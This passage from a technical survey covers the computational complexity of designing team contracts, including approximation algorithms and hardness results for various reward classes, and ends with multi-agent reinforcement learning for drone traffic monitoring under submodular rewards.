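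Removing a detector reduces the team's reward by 3 units if no other agent can fill its slot, but by only 2 if an agent can move over from a slot worth 1 unit. In the second case, the detector needs a share one and a half times as large. Both detectors need the larger share if u and w are on the same side of the cut, but only one does if they are on opposite sides. The principal therefore pays least when she finds the largest cut. An algorithm can convert any other team into one of this form without reducing the profit, so a PTAS for contracts would give a PTAS for Max-Cut on these graphs, which cannot exist unless P = NP.

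The choice of cut changes the profit by less than 0.001. The proof rules out getting arbitrarily close to the optimum for OXS rewards, and therefore for gross substitutes, but it does not rule out guaranteeing 99% of the optimum.

### Without diminishing returns

Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani show that no useful approximation is possible for ultra rewards, which need not be submodular. Their smallest example has four agents, each with a cost of 1/6. The chance of success is 1/12 if one agent works, 1/6 if two work (except for one secret pair, whose chance is 1/12), and 2/3 if three or four work.

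Two of the four possible teams of three do not contain the secret pair. In these, each agent adds 1/2 and needs a share of 1/3, so the principal keeps nothing. If the team contains the secret pair, the third member adds 7/12 and needs only 2/7. The principal then keeps 1/21 of the reward and earns about 0.032. The principal earns nothing from any other team.

With 40 agents, the secret set has 20 members, so value queries are as unlikely to find it as in the earlier example with one secret set. Demand queries do not help, because for ultra functions a polynomial number of value queries can answer each one. The share of the best profit that any efficient algorithm can guarantee therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. Slightly lowering the value of one secret set hardly mattered when the aim was to maximise f, but here it determines whether the principal earns anything, because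 her payments depend on differences between values.

A small change in the reward function f can greatly change the best profit, even if f is close to submodular. For subadditive rewards, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues slightly raise the value of a hidden team of n/2 + 1 agents. This raises the best profit by a factor of order √n, although f stays within a constant factor of a submodular function.

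| Rewards | Efficient algorithms | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-demand, uniform k-demand | exact optimum | |
| Additive, weighted partition matroid rank | FPTAS | exact optimum is NP-hard |
| Weighted matroid rank | EPTAS | no FPTAS |
| OXS, gross substitutes | constant factor | no PTAS unless P = NP |
| Submodular | constant factor | no PTAS, even with demand queries |
| XOS | constant factor with demand queries | order n^(1/6) with value queries alone |
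| Subadditive | factor of order n | order √n, even with demand queries |
| Ultra | | exponential, even with demand queries |

### A constant-factor algorithm for submodular rewards

Dütting, Ezra and colleagues found the first algorithm that guarantees a constant share of the best profit for every submodular reward. It selects a team by giving each agent an artificial price, which is not what the agent eventually receives. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani refined it, and their version works roughly as follows:

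1. Compute the profit f({i}) − cᵢ from each agent alone, and remember the best.
2. Guess a number x that is comparable to the reward of the best team.
3. Give each agent the price √(cᵢ · x).
4. Make a demand query at these prices, and call the answer T.
5. Remove agents from T one at a time. Of all the sets along the way, keep the set U whose reward is closest to x/2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with other guesses, each larger than the last by a fixed factor. Then return the most profitable team found.

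*Team U is cheap to pay.* Each agent in T adds at least their price to the reward of the others, since otherwise T would be better without them. Pruning T to U can only raise the marginal values of the agents who remain. So if agent i adds mᵢ to the reward of the rest of U, then mᵢ ≥ √(cᵢ · x), and their share cᵢ/mᵢ is at most mᵢ/x. By diminishing returns, the mᵢ add up to at most f(U), so the shares add up to at most f(U)/x. If f(U) = x/2, the shares add up to at most 1/2, so the principal keeps at least half of the reward and earns at least x/4.

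*The set T has enough reward.* Suppose the best team has reward F and total share t. For each member i, √cᵢ is the product of the square roots of i's share and marginal value. The shares add up to t and the marginal values to at most F, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the √cᵢ add up to at most √(tF). The best team's total price is therefore at most √(tFx). At these prices, T's reward minus its total price is at least the best team's, so f(T) ≥ F − √(tFx).

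For example, let F = 0.8 and t = 1/4, so the best profit is 0.6. With the guess x = 0.8, the best team's total price is at most 0.4, so T has a reward of at least 0.4. If pruning brings the reward down to 0.4, the shares add up to at most 1/2 and the profit is at least 0.2, a third of the best. For any other value of t, a suitable x guarantees more than a third.

Pruning can reach x/2 almost exactly only if each agent contributes little. Agents who contribute a lot raise the factor from 3 to 3.287. To handle them, the algorithm also repeats the search on smaller pools that exclude the agents who would need the largest shares on their own. At most one member of the best team can need so large a share that the search has to exclude them, and hiring that agent alone yields enough profit in the case where they matter most.

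In the uniform k-demand example with v = 0.2, the guess x = 0.8 gives prices of about 0.126, 0.179 and 0.253. Each agent adds 0.2, so the demand query returns the first two. Their reward of 0.4 is exactly x/2, so the algorithm doesn't need to prune and finds the best team.

### From 258 to 2.311

The original algorithm guaranteed only 1/258 of the best profit. It removed agents until the team's reward was at most about 1/32 of the guess, which guaranteed 1/128 of the best team's reward if every agent was small. Allowing for large agents roughly halved that fraction.

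It also relied on demand queries, which can be hard to answer. With value queries alone, an algorithm can find a set T with

f(T) − price of T ≥ (1 − 1/e) · f(S) − price of S

for every set S. Some agents in T may add less than their price, so the algorithm removes them before it continues. This raised the original factor to about 643. Aharoni and colleagues improved the factors to 188 and 468, and their guarantees hold even when the comparison is with the highest welfare instead of the highest profit. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani reduced them to 3.287 and 6.128, mainly by taking into account how much of the reward the best team receives. For gross substitutes, the greedy demand algorithm answers the demand queries, so value queries suffice for 3.287.

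In November 2026, Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Team Contracts*, reached 2.311 with value queries alone.

| Result | With value and demand queries | With value queries alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dütting, Ezra and colleagues | 258 | 643 |
| Aharoni and colleagues | 188 | 468 |
| Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani | 3.287 | 6.128 |
| Dütting, Li and colleagues | 2.311 | 2.311 |

The new algorithm builds a team greedily by marginal value per unit of √cᵢ, then decides whether to keep or drop each agent. Suppose it has reserved a share of 0.1 for an agent, which would be enough if the agent added 0.2 to the team's reward, but the agent adds only 0.1. Keeping the agent requires a share of 0.2, and dropping them loses 0.1 of reward. Deciding by a fair coin flip would, on average, use the reserved share of 0.1 and lose 0.05 of reward.

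In general, if an agent adds a fraction q of the expected amount d, the algorithm could keep that agent with probability q. The average share would then equal the reserved share, and the average loss would be q(1 − q) · d, which is at most d/4. The algorithm avoids random choices by tracking an estimate of the final outcome and picking the option with the better estimate, which is at least as good as the average. It then refills the team greedily and prunes it again, repeating until the reward is high enough.

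The factor of 2.311 is mainly of theoretical interest. Its algorithm considers the agents who would need more than a tiny share on their own, and tries every set of them up to a size limit. Even at the loosest accuracy the proof allows, the limit is above 10⁵⁰, so for any real team the algorithm would try practically every subset of the agents with positive costs. With 30 agents, the 3.287 algorithm needs about 8,000 demand queries to come within 0.1 of its factor.

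Dütting, Li and colleagues developed the rule for keeping or dropping agents to study a principal who knows more about the project than the agents do. Hiding information can help her, because an agent who does not know how much their work matters today responds to its average effect. If she reveals everything, an agent whose work matters little today needs a larger share. With submodular rewards, she can drop that agent without making the others more expensive, and she still earns at least 3/4 of what she would under the best way of revealing information. With supermodular rewards, dropping one agent can ruin the project. In an example with two agents, she makes a profit if she reveals nothing but earns nothing if she reveals everything.

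The researchers obtained the paper's first results on their own. Language models then helped them tighten the bound to 3/4 and turn the pruning rule into an algorithm. The models also wrote proofs that the proof checker Lean verified.

### How much room is left

Dütting, Ezra and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a factor arbitrarily close to 1 for submodular rewards unless it makes exponentially many queries. They hide a team T of k = n/5 good agents. A group S of up to k agents usually has a reward of √(|S|/k), and larger groups have a reward of 1. Groups of fewer than k agents that include more than k/2 good ones have a slightly lower reward. T still has a reward of 1, so each of its members adds more than a member of another group of k agents would, and needs a smaller share of the reward.

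With costs of 1/(8k²) and a large k, a typical group of k agents yields a profit of about 0.75, and T yields about 0.787. To get within a factor of 1.03 of the best profit, an algorithm must find a group of at most k agents that includes at least k/2 good ones, and such groups are exponentially rare. Demand queries do not help, because an algorithm can answer each one for these functions with a polynomial number of value queries.

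The best factor an efficient algorithm can achieve with both kinds of query is therefore between about 1.03 and 2.311. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger proved earlier that no efficient algorithm using only value queries can achieve a factor below 1.42 unless P = NP.

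## Paying agents with several actions under a budget

In the work-or-shirk model, each agent makes a single yes-or-no decision. But an engineer at a startup may write code, review it and test it, in any combination. Suppose each agent has their own set of actions and can choose any subset of it. The actions chosen by all the agents form a set S, and the project succeeds with probability f(S). An agent who takes action j bears a cost cⱼ, and an agent's costs add up. As before, the principal pays agent i a share αᵢ of the reward if the project succeeds.

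She may also have a budget B that limits the sum of the shares. A startup that must keep part of its equity for investors has such a limit. With submodular rewards, several actions per agent and a budget below 1, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit.

### One agent with several actions

Feldman gives an example with one agent and an additive reward. Three actions add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the chance of success and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent takes an action if their share of the reward it adds is at least its cost, so the three actions need shares of at least 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5.

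| Share | Actions taken | Chance of success | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | the first | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | the first two | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4/5 | all three | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The principal doesn't need to consider any other positive share, because a share between two of these pays more than the lower one for the same actions. The shares at which the agent's choice changes are called critical values. Here the best share is 1/2. A budget of 0.4 rules it out, so the principal offers 1/3 and earns 0.20.

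For a general reward function, the agent chooses the set S that maximises α·f(S) minus its cost, which is a demand query with price cⱼ/α for action j. If the reward satisfies gross substitutes, there are O(n²) critical values for n actions, and an algorithm can find them all with value queries, so the best contract for one agent is easy to compute. For submodular rewards, finding the best contract exactly is NP-hard, but demand queries allow an FPTAS for every monotone reward under any budget.

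### Several agents and the ownership of actions

With several agents, a set S is an equilibrium if no agent gains by switching to a different subset of their own actions. The work-or-shirk payment formula is no longer enough, because an agent whose share covers the cost of one action may still prefer another.

It also matters who owns which action. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents and four actions, each of which adds 1/4 to the chance of success. Agent 1 owns actions 1 and 2, and agent 2 owns actions 3 and 4. Actions 2 and 3 cost 1/8 each, action 1 costs very slightly less, and action 4 costs very slightly more. A share of 1/2 makes agent 1 take actions 1 and 2, and the principal earns (1 − 1/2) · 1/2 = 1/4.

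Actions 2 and 3 have the same cost and add the same amount, but the principal cannot swap them because they belong to different agents. To get actions 1 and 3, she has to pay each agent a share of about 1/2, which leaves her almost nothing. One share can motivate an agent to take many actions, so it is cheaper to pay a few agents who each do a lot than many who each do a little. A demand query doesn't account for this because it treats every action as a separate item, regardless of which agent it belongs to.

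### Three conditions that together rule out any guarantee

In *One Action Too Many*, Feldman and colleagues prove that for submodular rewards and any budget strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm with polynomially many value and demand queries can guarantee any finite approximation factor, even one that grows arbitrarily fast with the number of agents. A randomised algorithm can achieve such a factor only with exponentially small probability. The result holds for profit, the chance of success and welfare, and it does not assume that P ≠ NP. It holds even when one agent has two actions and every other agent has only one.

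Removing any one of the three conditions brings back a constant factor:

| Rewards | Actions per agent | Budget | Efficient algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular | one | below 1 | constant factor |
| Submodular | several | none | constant factor for profit |
| Gross substitutes | several | below 1 | constant factor |
| Submodular | several | below 1 | no finite factor |

### A good action, a bad action and a secret team

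The proof uses n workers, who can each work or shirk, and one specialist with two actions, a good one and a bad one. A secret team A′ contains exactly half of the workers. The reward has three parts:

- a unit-demand part over the specialist's actions, worth 1/2 if the good action is present and ε if only the bad one is;
- a uniform (n/2 + 1)-demand part, in which each worker and the bad action add ε until there are n/2 + 1 of them;
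- a dent, which lowers the value by ε/2 if the bad action is present and the workers are exactly those in A′.

The uniform part, including its dent, is ε times the function from the earlier example with one secret set, so it is monotone and submodular. Adding a unit-demand function preserves both properties.

Take n = 4, B = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. There are six possible pairs of workers, and one of them is A′.

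| Action | Cost | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Working | ε³ | 0.000001 |
| Good action | (B − (n/2) · ε²)/2 | 0.2499 |
| Bad action | (3/2) · εB | 0.0075 |

The principal offers 0.0001 to each member of A′ and 0.4998 to the specialist, which uses up the budget of 0.5. Each member of A′ adds 0.01, so a share of 0.0001 exactly covers their cost. The specialist compares four options:

| Specialist's choice | Net gain if A′ works | Net gain if another pair works |
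|---|---|---|
| Neither action | 0 | 0 |
| Good action | 0 | 0 |
| Bad action | −0.000003 | 0.002496 |
| Both actions | −0.005001 | −0.002502 |

When A′ works, the dent reduces what the bad action adds from 0.02 to 0.015, just too little to cover its cost. The specialist is then indifferent between doing nothing and taking the good action, so the good action together with A′ is an equilibrium. The reward in this equilibrium is 0.52, and the principal's profit is 0.26.

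Every other affordable equilibrium has a reward of at most 0.04, because the specialist does not take the good action. That action adds 0.5 and costs 0.2499, so the specialist needs a share of at least 0.4998 to take it. This leaves at most 0.0002 of the budget, enough for two workers. Unless these two are the members of A′, the bad action adds 0.02 and the specialist prefers it: even with the whole budget as the specialist's share, the good action yields a net gain of 0.0001 and the bad one 0.0025. The specialist will not take both actions, because the bad action adds at most 0.01 once the good one is taken and would need a share of at least 0.75, which exceeds the budget. Without the good action, the reward is at most 0.01 from the unit-demand part and 0.03 from the uniform part.

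An algorithm that misses A′ therefore gets at most 1/13 of the best reward. With ε = 0.0001 it gets less than 1/1,000, and smaller values of ε make this fraction as small as one likes. The counting argument and Yao's principle show that, with many workers, an algorithm that makes polynomially many value queries will almost certainly miss A′.

### Why demand queries do not help

In Blumrosen and Nisan's example, a single demand query reveals a hidden set because that set is worth more than others of its size. Here the only sign of A′ is a set that is worth slightly less, and is therefore a worse purchase.

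A demand query for this reward can be answered with 12 value queries. All workers are interchangeable except for the dent, so the best purchase normally takes the cheapest workers, as long as they cost less than ε each, up to a limit of n/2 + 1. Let t be the number of workers that this rule selects. Depending on what the specialist does, the best purchase contains one of three groups:

- the t cheapest workers;
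- the t − 1 cheapest;
- the t − 2 cheapest and the t-th cheapest, which avoids the dent if the t − 1 cheapest workers happen to be A′.

Each of the three groups can be combined with neither of the specialist's two actions, either one, or both, which gives 3 · 4 = 12 sets to compare. A polynomial number of demand queries therefore reveals no more than a polynomial number of value queries would.

### What the budget does

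A slightly larger budget would make this example easy. For the specialist to choose the good action without any help from A′, it must beat the bad one:

0.5α − 0.2499 ≥ 0.02α − 0.0075, or α ≥ 0.505.

At a share of 0.505, the specialist takes the good action even if no worker does anything. The principal then gets a reward of 0.5 and a profit of 0.2475, about 95% of the best profit under the budget of 0.5, without any information about A′. The costs in the proof depend on B, so this gap can occur just above any budget below 1.

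If B = 1, the construction no longer limits profit, because the equilibrium with A′ uses up the whole reward and leaves the principal no profit.

### Two corrections to the printed proof

The paper requires ε to be less than 4n/B, which is 32 in the example, but the last step of the proof needs a much smaller ε. That step shows that the specialist gains more than (B/2) · ε − nε² from the bad action and less than nε² from the good action. These bounds guarantee that the specialist gains more from the bad action only if ε ≤ B/(4n), which is 0.03125 in the example, so ε = 0.01 is small enough.

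The printed condition can fail, for example when n = 4, B = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The good action then costs 0.04 and the bad one 0.015. If the specialist gets the whole budget, it earns 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 from the good action and 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005 from the bad one, so it takes the good action. The principal therefore gets a reward of 0.5 without knowing A′.

The version above also changes the dent slightly, so that it applies whether or not the good action is present. In the paper it applies only when the good action is absent, which makes the reward not submodular. In the example, the second member of A′ would then add 0.005 to a set with the first member and the bad action, but 0.01 to the same set with the good action included. With this change the rest of the proof still works, and the theorem stands because ε can be as small as necessary.

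### Best-response monotonicity

The example works because the specialist may do something less useful when the others do less. If one member of A′ stops working, the bad action adds 0.02 again, the specialist switches to it, and the reward falls from 0.52 to 0.03.

This cannot happen with submodular rewards if each agent has only one action. When others stop working, an agent's marginal value stays the same or rises, so anyone who was willing to work for a given share still is. Feldman and colleagues call the general version of this property best-response monotonicity. It holds if, whenever the other agents drop some of their equilibrium actions, each agent has a best response that includes all of their own equilibrium actions.

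Submodularity does not guarantee this for agents with several actions, because a colleague's departure may raise the value of an alternative action by more than that of the current one. Gross substitutes rules this out, and the proof turns the agent's decision into a purchase:

1. Give each of the agent's own actions the price cⱼ/αᵢ.
2. Give every action that the other agents are taking a price of −1, so that the buyer is paid to take it.
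3. Give every action that the other agents are not taking a price of 2. No action can be worth that much, because f is at most 1.

A best purchase then consists of exactly the actions the others are taking, plus a best response by agent i. If the others drop some actions, the prices of those actions rise from −1 to 2, and the prices of agent i's actions stay the same. By the gross substitutes property, some best purchase at the new prices still contains all of agent i's previous actions.

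The secret-team reward violates gross substitutes in the same way as the facility-location example with two users. The bad action overlaps with the good action in the unit-demand part and with the workers in the uniform part, but the good action does not overlap with the workers.

### From monotonicity to a constant factor

An earlier algorithm by Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Kesselheim guarantees a constant fraction of the best profit when rewards are submodular, each agent has several actions and there is no budget. To use it under a budget, Feldman and colleagues show that the principal can cut the total share of the reward paid to agents and still keep a constant fraction of the reward.

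The main tool is a lemma about doubling the shares. Suppose that at shares α, no agent gains by dropping some of their actions in S. Let S′ be any equilibrium at shares 2α, and consider agent i's actions in S but not in S′.

- Agent i does not want to add them to S′, so they cost at least 2αᵢ times what they would add there.
- Agent i did not want to drop them from S, so they cost at most αᵢ times what they add there.

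These actions would therefore add at most half as much to S′ as they add to S. Summed over all agents, the missing actions would add at most f(S)/2 to S′, so f(S′) ≥ f(S)/2. A tiny extra share handles the case of agents whose original share is zero.

Doubling works under a budget as long as no agent's share is too large. If one agent has more than three quarters of the budget, the others have less than a quarter between them, so the principal can double their shares and keep at least half of the reward they produce. She cannot double the large agent's share, but she doesn't need to if rewards satisfy gross substitutes. By best-response monotonicity, that agent takes at least the same actions when hired alone at the same share, and the method of critical values finds the best contract for one agent. This step fails in the secret-team example because the specialist takes the bad action when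 working alone for 0.4998.

If no agent has so large a share, the principal can split the team into five groups and keep the one with the largest reward, which is at least a fifth of the team's reward. Any agent with more than a sixth of the total share forms a separate group, and each of the other groups has at most about a third of the total. If the chosen group is a single agent with more than a sixth of the total share, the principal hires that agent alone at the same share. Otherwise she doubles the group's shares, which keeps at least a tenth of the reward and costs at most 5/6 of the original total. Similar steps connect any two budgets, since multiplying all costs and shares by the same number does not change what the agents do. They also connect profit with welfare and with the chance of success. Together, these steps multiply the original algorithm's factor by about 6,000, so the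 guarantee is constant but very weak.

For additive rewards there is an FPTAS under any budget. An agent with share α takes every action whose cost is at most α times its value, so the algorithm can sort each agent's actions by cost-to-value ratio and only has to choose where to cut off each list. The rest of the algorithm is much like the earlier one for partition matroids.

### Hard cases without a budget

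Some problems are harder when agents have several actions, even if the principal can spend the whole reward. For partition matroid ranks, the work-or-shirk model has an FPTAS, but *Equal-Pay Contracts* proves that guaranteeing 70% of the best profit is NP-hard with several actions, even if all the weights are equal.

The proof starts from a version of Feige's hardness result for coverage functions. Given a collection of sets that each contain 1/k of all points, it is NP-hard to distinguish between two cases. In the favourable case, some k of the sets cover all the points. In the unfavourable case, any b of the sets, for b up to 2k, cover at most a fraction 1 − e^(−b/k) + 0.01 of the points.

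Each set becomes an agent, and each point in the set becomes one of that agent's actions. The reward is the fraction of points that at least one action covers. This is the rank function of a partition matroid over the actions, scaled to at most 1, because each point is a category and only one action per category counts. The reward behaves like a coverage function over the agents.

If N is the number of points, every action costs 1/(2kN) and adds at most 1/N. No agent does anything for a share below 1/(2k), and at exactly that share an agent is willing to cover every point that nobody else covers. In the favourable case, the principal pays k agents a total share of 1/2, succeeds for certain and earns 0.5. In the unfavourable case, b agents bring her at most

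(1 − b/(2k)) · (1 − e^(−b/k) + 0.01),

which is always less than 0.35. An algorithm that guaranteed 70% of the best profit could tell the two cases apart.

For XOS rewards, no constant-factor approximation is possible when agents have several actions, although one exists with demand queries when each agent can only work or shirk. Suppose there are ten million agents with 1,000 actions each, and 100 of the agents form a secret group. Before scaling, the reward for any non-empty set of actions is the largest of three numbers: the number of agents who take at least one action, a tenth of the number of actions taken in the secret group, and 1,000. Each action costs 1/2,000 on the same scale.

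If the principal pays each member of the secret group 1/200 of the reward, they take all 100,000 of their actions. The reward is then 10,000, and she keeps half of it. If at most ten members of the group get that much, the reward is at most 2,000. Demand queries rarely help her find the group, because buying one cheap action from each of many agents usually gives more value than buying many actions from a few. In larger examples of this kind, the best approximation factor an algorithm can guarantee with polynomially many queries grows at least in proportion to n^(1/7), where n is the number of agents.

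### Equal pay

In the hard cases for matroid ranks and XOS rewards, the best contract gives every paid agent the same share, so requiring equal pay does not make these problems easier. It does help with additive rewards, where the optimal equal-pay contract is easy to compute but the optimal unrestricted contract is NP-hard to find. Once the common share is fixed, each agent's contribution is fixed, so the principal can rank the agents by contribution and try every team size. The principal only needs to check shares at which some agent adds an action.

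For submodular rewards, Feldman and colleagues find an equal-pay contract that is within a constant factor of the best one. With equal shares, total pay depends on the number of agents on the team, so their algorithm has to find valuable actions that belong to few agents. It chooses greedily at two levels, first among each agent's actions and then among the agents.

Equal pay can cost the principal a lot. Suppose 1,000 agents can each work or shirk, agent i adds an amount proportional to 1/i to the chance of success, and all 1,000 working together succeed for certain. Their costs are such that the share agent i needs is also proportional to 1/i, and these shares add up to 1/2. With individual shares, the principal hires everyone and earns 0.5. With equal shares, she must give everyone she hires the largest share any of them needs. Her best choice is then to hire the first four agents at about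 0.067 each, for a profit of about 0.20.

The ratio of the best profit with individual shares to the best profit without them can grow in proportion to log n/log log n, where n is the number of agents. Feldman and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than this for any XOS reward, even when agents have several actions.

### Two agents are enough

The hardness results so far need many agents. Ezra and colleagues later showed that two agents with several actions are already enough, again without a budget. They extend critical values to teams: a critical contract consists of the smallest shares that support a particular set of actions. The best contract is always one of these, but finding it can be hard for three reasons. There may be too many critical contracts, they may be hard to locate, or a given contract may have many equilibria among which the best is hard to find. For each difficulty,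 there is a class of rewards in which it is the only one:

| Rewards, two agents | Number of critical contracts | Locating them | Best equilibrium of a contract | Best contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted matroid rank | polynomial | easy | easy | exact optimum |
| Weighted matroid rank | polynomial | easy | no PTAS | no PTAS |
| Gross substitutes, special cases | polynomial | exponentially many queries | easy | no PTAS |
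| Supermodular | can be more than polynomial | easy if there are few | easy | no finite factor |

The results for weighted matroid ranks and for the supermodular optimum assume that P ≠ NP. The limit for gross substitutes concerns the number of queries an algorithm needs, so it does not depend on that assumption.

*Choosing an equilibrium.* With weighted matroid rank rewards, two agents with m actions in total have at most about m⁴ critical contracts, and an algorithm can list a set of candidates that includes them all. Finding the best equilibrium is still hard enough to rule out a PTAS. The proof uses the problem of colouring elements red or blue so that as many given triples as possible contain both colours. One agent owns red actions and the other blue ones. Two very valuable actions force the principal to offer each agent a share close to 1/4, and at exactly 1/4 each, every colouring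 corresponds to an equilibrium. The reward increases with the number of two-coloured triples, so finding the best equilibrium means finding the best colouring. Raising the proportion of two-coloured triples from 95% to 100% increases profit by only about 0.02%, so the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm that guarantees 99% of the best profit.

With gross substitutes, the agents' actions partly replace one another, so paying one agent more can make the other drop actions. Ezra and colleagues use this to construct cases where a profitable equilibrium exists only at one exact pair of shares, where the agents are indifferent. Although the number of critical contracts grows only in proportion to the number of actions, getting within a factor of 64/63 of the best profit can take exponentially many queries, even if the algorithm can request all the best equilibria of any contract it proposes.

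With supermodular rewards, the best equilibrium of a given contract is easy to find. Each agent starts with all actions and repeatedly drops those not worth their cost. Because returns increase, dropping an action never makes another more attractive, so the process ends at the largest equilibrium, which is also the best for the principal. But two agents can have exponentially many relevant contracts. In the proof, the principal shifts pay from one agent to the other while keeping the total fixed, and this passes through 2^k intervals, one for each subset of k numbers. She can make a profit only if some subset adds up to a given target. An algorithm that approximated the best profit within any finite factor could tell a positive profit from zero, and so would solve this NP-hard problem. By contrast, a single agent with supermodular rewards has no more critical values than actions.

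The same paper closes a gap for subadditive rewards, where the best known factor was of order n and the known limit was of order √n. Its algorithm tries each agent alone. It also splits the agents arbitrarily into about √n groups, offers every member of a group the same share of about 1/(4√n), and finds an equilibrium for each group with one demand query. It then returns the most profitable contract it found, which provably earns at least 1/(8,000√n) of the best profit for any number of agents and actions. All of these contracts pay equal shares, so the loss from equal pay under subadditive rewards is also at most of order √n. Ezra and colleagues first proved the result for a fixed number of agents, then removed that restriction with help from the language model GPT-5.4.

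## Robot teams that learn under diminishing rewards

Robots need no incentives to follow instructions, but directing a team of them is difficult because they have to travel. Suppose a fleet of drones monitors traffic on a city's roads. If a drone has just passed over a road, another look by any drone adds little, so the fleet's reward has diminishing returns. However, the operator cannot choose an arbitrary set of visits, because each drone's visits must lie on a path that it can fly.

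A policy is a rule that selects each drone's next move. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high expected total reward, often by trial and error. Standard methods assume that the total is a sum of single-step rewards, each depending only on the current situation. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) drops this assumption and uses traffic monitoring as its main example.

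### The traffic-monitoring reward

The drones fly over a grid of junctions for H time steps. In each step, a drone moves to a neighbouring junction or stays, and monitors every road that meets its junction. A visit is a (time, junction) pair.

Each road e has a maximum importance wₑ, which the fleet earns when it first monitors the road. The road's importance then drops to zero and recovers. After ℓ steps it is back to wₑ · α(ℓ), where α(ℓ) = 1 − e^(−βℓ) and β is the recovery rate. The reward of a set B of visits is

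F(B) = Σₑ Σₜ wₑ · α(ℓₑ(t)).

The inner sum runs over the times t at which some visit in B monitors road e, and ℓₑ(t) is the number of steps since the previous such time. At the first such time, α is 1.

At β = 0.5, a road regains 39% of its importance after one step, 63% after two and 86% after four. Suppose a road has a maximum importance of 1, and a drone monitors it at time 2:

| Other times at which the fleet monitors the road | Value added at time 2 |
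|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 0 | 0.632 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.400 |
| 0, 2 and 4 | 0 |

In the third row, the visit at time 2 earns 0.632, but it lowers the value of the visit at time 4 from 0.865 to 0.632.

In general, a new visit splits the gap between two existing ones into parts of length a and b. It adds

wₑ · (α(a) + α(b) − α(a + b)) = wₑ · α(a) · α(b),

where a missing neighbour counts as an infinite gap. This is never negative, so F is monotone. Further visits can only shorten a and b, so they never raise the marginal value of the new visit, and F is submodular. It makes no difference which drone makes the other visits, so returns diminish across drones as well as over time.

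The proof works whenever a road's importance recovers at a rate that never increases. Suppose instead that the importance stayed at zero for one step after a visit and returned in full after two. Visits at times 0 and 2 would earn 2, but adding a visit at time 1 would reduce the total to 1, so the reward would not be monotone.

### Visits must form a path

When an algorithm may choose any set of up to k elements, removing an element from an allowed set leaves another allowed set. This isn't always true of drone flights, because removing a visit can leave a gap that no drone can cross.

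Greedy choices can therefore miss the best path. Suppose a drone has time for two moves. The junction to its left is worth 2 and has nothing beyond it. The junction to its right is worth 1 and leads to another worth 10. A greedy drone goes left and earns 2, while the best path goes right and earns 11.

If rewards add up over time, backward induction solves this problem. It computes the best total reward from each junction with one move left, then with two moves left, and so on. This works because the value of the remaining flight depends only on the drone's position and the time. With diminishing returns, that value also depends on which roads the fleet has already monitored.

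The best policy may therefore need the whole history. Suppose wind blows a drone to road A or road B with equal probability. The drone then returns to the junction and chooses one of the two roads. Each road gives a reward of 1, but only on the first visit. A policy that uses the history picks the other road and earns 2, while one that uses only the position and the time earns 1.5 on average.

Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) prove in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* that if moves are deterministic and the starting point is fixed, some optimal policy depends only on position and time. Such a policy doesn't need the history, but it can still be hard to find.

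### Hardness for a single drone

Prajapat and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value, OPT, for every monotone submodular reward, even with one agent and deterministic moves. For any γ > 0, no such algorithm can guarantee a value of at least OPT/(log OPT)^(1 − γ).

The proof assumes that NP is not contained in ZTIME(n^polylog(n)), meaning that some problem in NP has no randomised algorithm that is always correct and runs in expected quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent of n may grow like a power of log n. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP.

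*Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) derives the limit from the group Steiner tree problem, the problem of finding the minimum-weight network that connects at least one point from each of several groups. A drone with limited flying time that gets a reward of 1 for each group it reaches faces a similar task. If the groups do not overlap, this reward is a partition matroid rank function, which is easy to maximise when an algorithm can choose any k points but hard when the points must lie on a path the drone has time to fly.

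If an agent can move directly from any place to any other with nearly certain success, its path hardly matters. Prajapat and colleagues prove that in this case their algorithm SUBPO, which adjusts a policy step by step towards higher marginal values, achieves the usual 1 − 1/e approximation if the policy has a suitable form.

### Optimising one drone after another

Twenty drones on a grid of 400 junctions have about 10⁵² joint positions, too many for backward induction. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by finding the drones' policies one at a time. It assumes, first, that each drone's movement depends only on its own position and action and, second, that the total reward is a sum over time steps, where each step's reward is monotone and submodular in what the drones do at that step. The traffic example meets the second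 assumption only if every road recovers fully after one step.

Their algorithm, Greedy Policy Optimization (GPO), works as follows:

1. Find the best policy for the first drone on its own, by backward induction.
2. Simulate many flights of the drones that already have policies.
3. For the next drone, estimate how much each action would add on average to what those drones earn at the same moment.
4. Use these estimates as rewards, find the drone's best policy by backward induction, and return to step 2.

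Apart from a sampling error, the team's expected reward V is at least half of the best possible value V*. The proof is like the one for greedy division of items, but uses a second team that follows the best joint policy instead of the best division. Suppose the second team's drones join the trained team one at a time. By diminishing returns, the second team's drone i adds at most what it would add to trained drones 1 to i − 1 alone. Trained drone i's policy maximises that amount, so trained drone i adds at least as much. Summing over all drones gives V* − V ≤ V.

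One step of the printed proof needs correcting. The best joint policy may steer a drone according to where the others are, so the proof needs a policy for that drone alone that produces the same positions and actions with the same probabilities. Chen and colleagues define this policy by summing action probabilities over all positions of the other drones, but these sums can exceed 1. Zolfimoselo and colleagues correct this by weighting each situation by its probability, which gives a valid policy.

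The algorithm cannot guarantee more than half of the optimal reward, because for a single time step it is the greedy algorithm for a partition matroid in which each drone's actions form one category.

### Pre-window curvature

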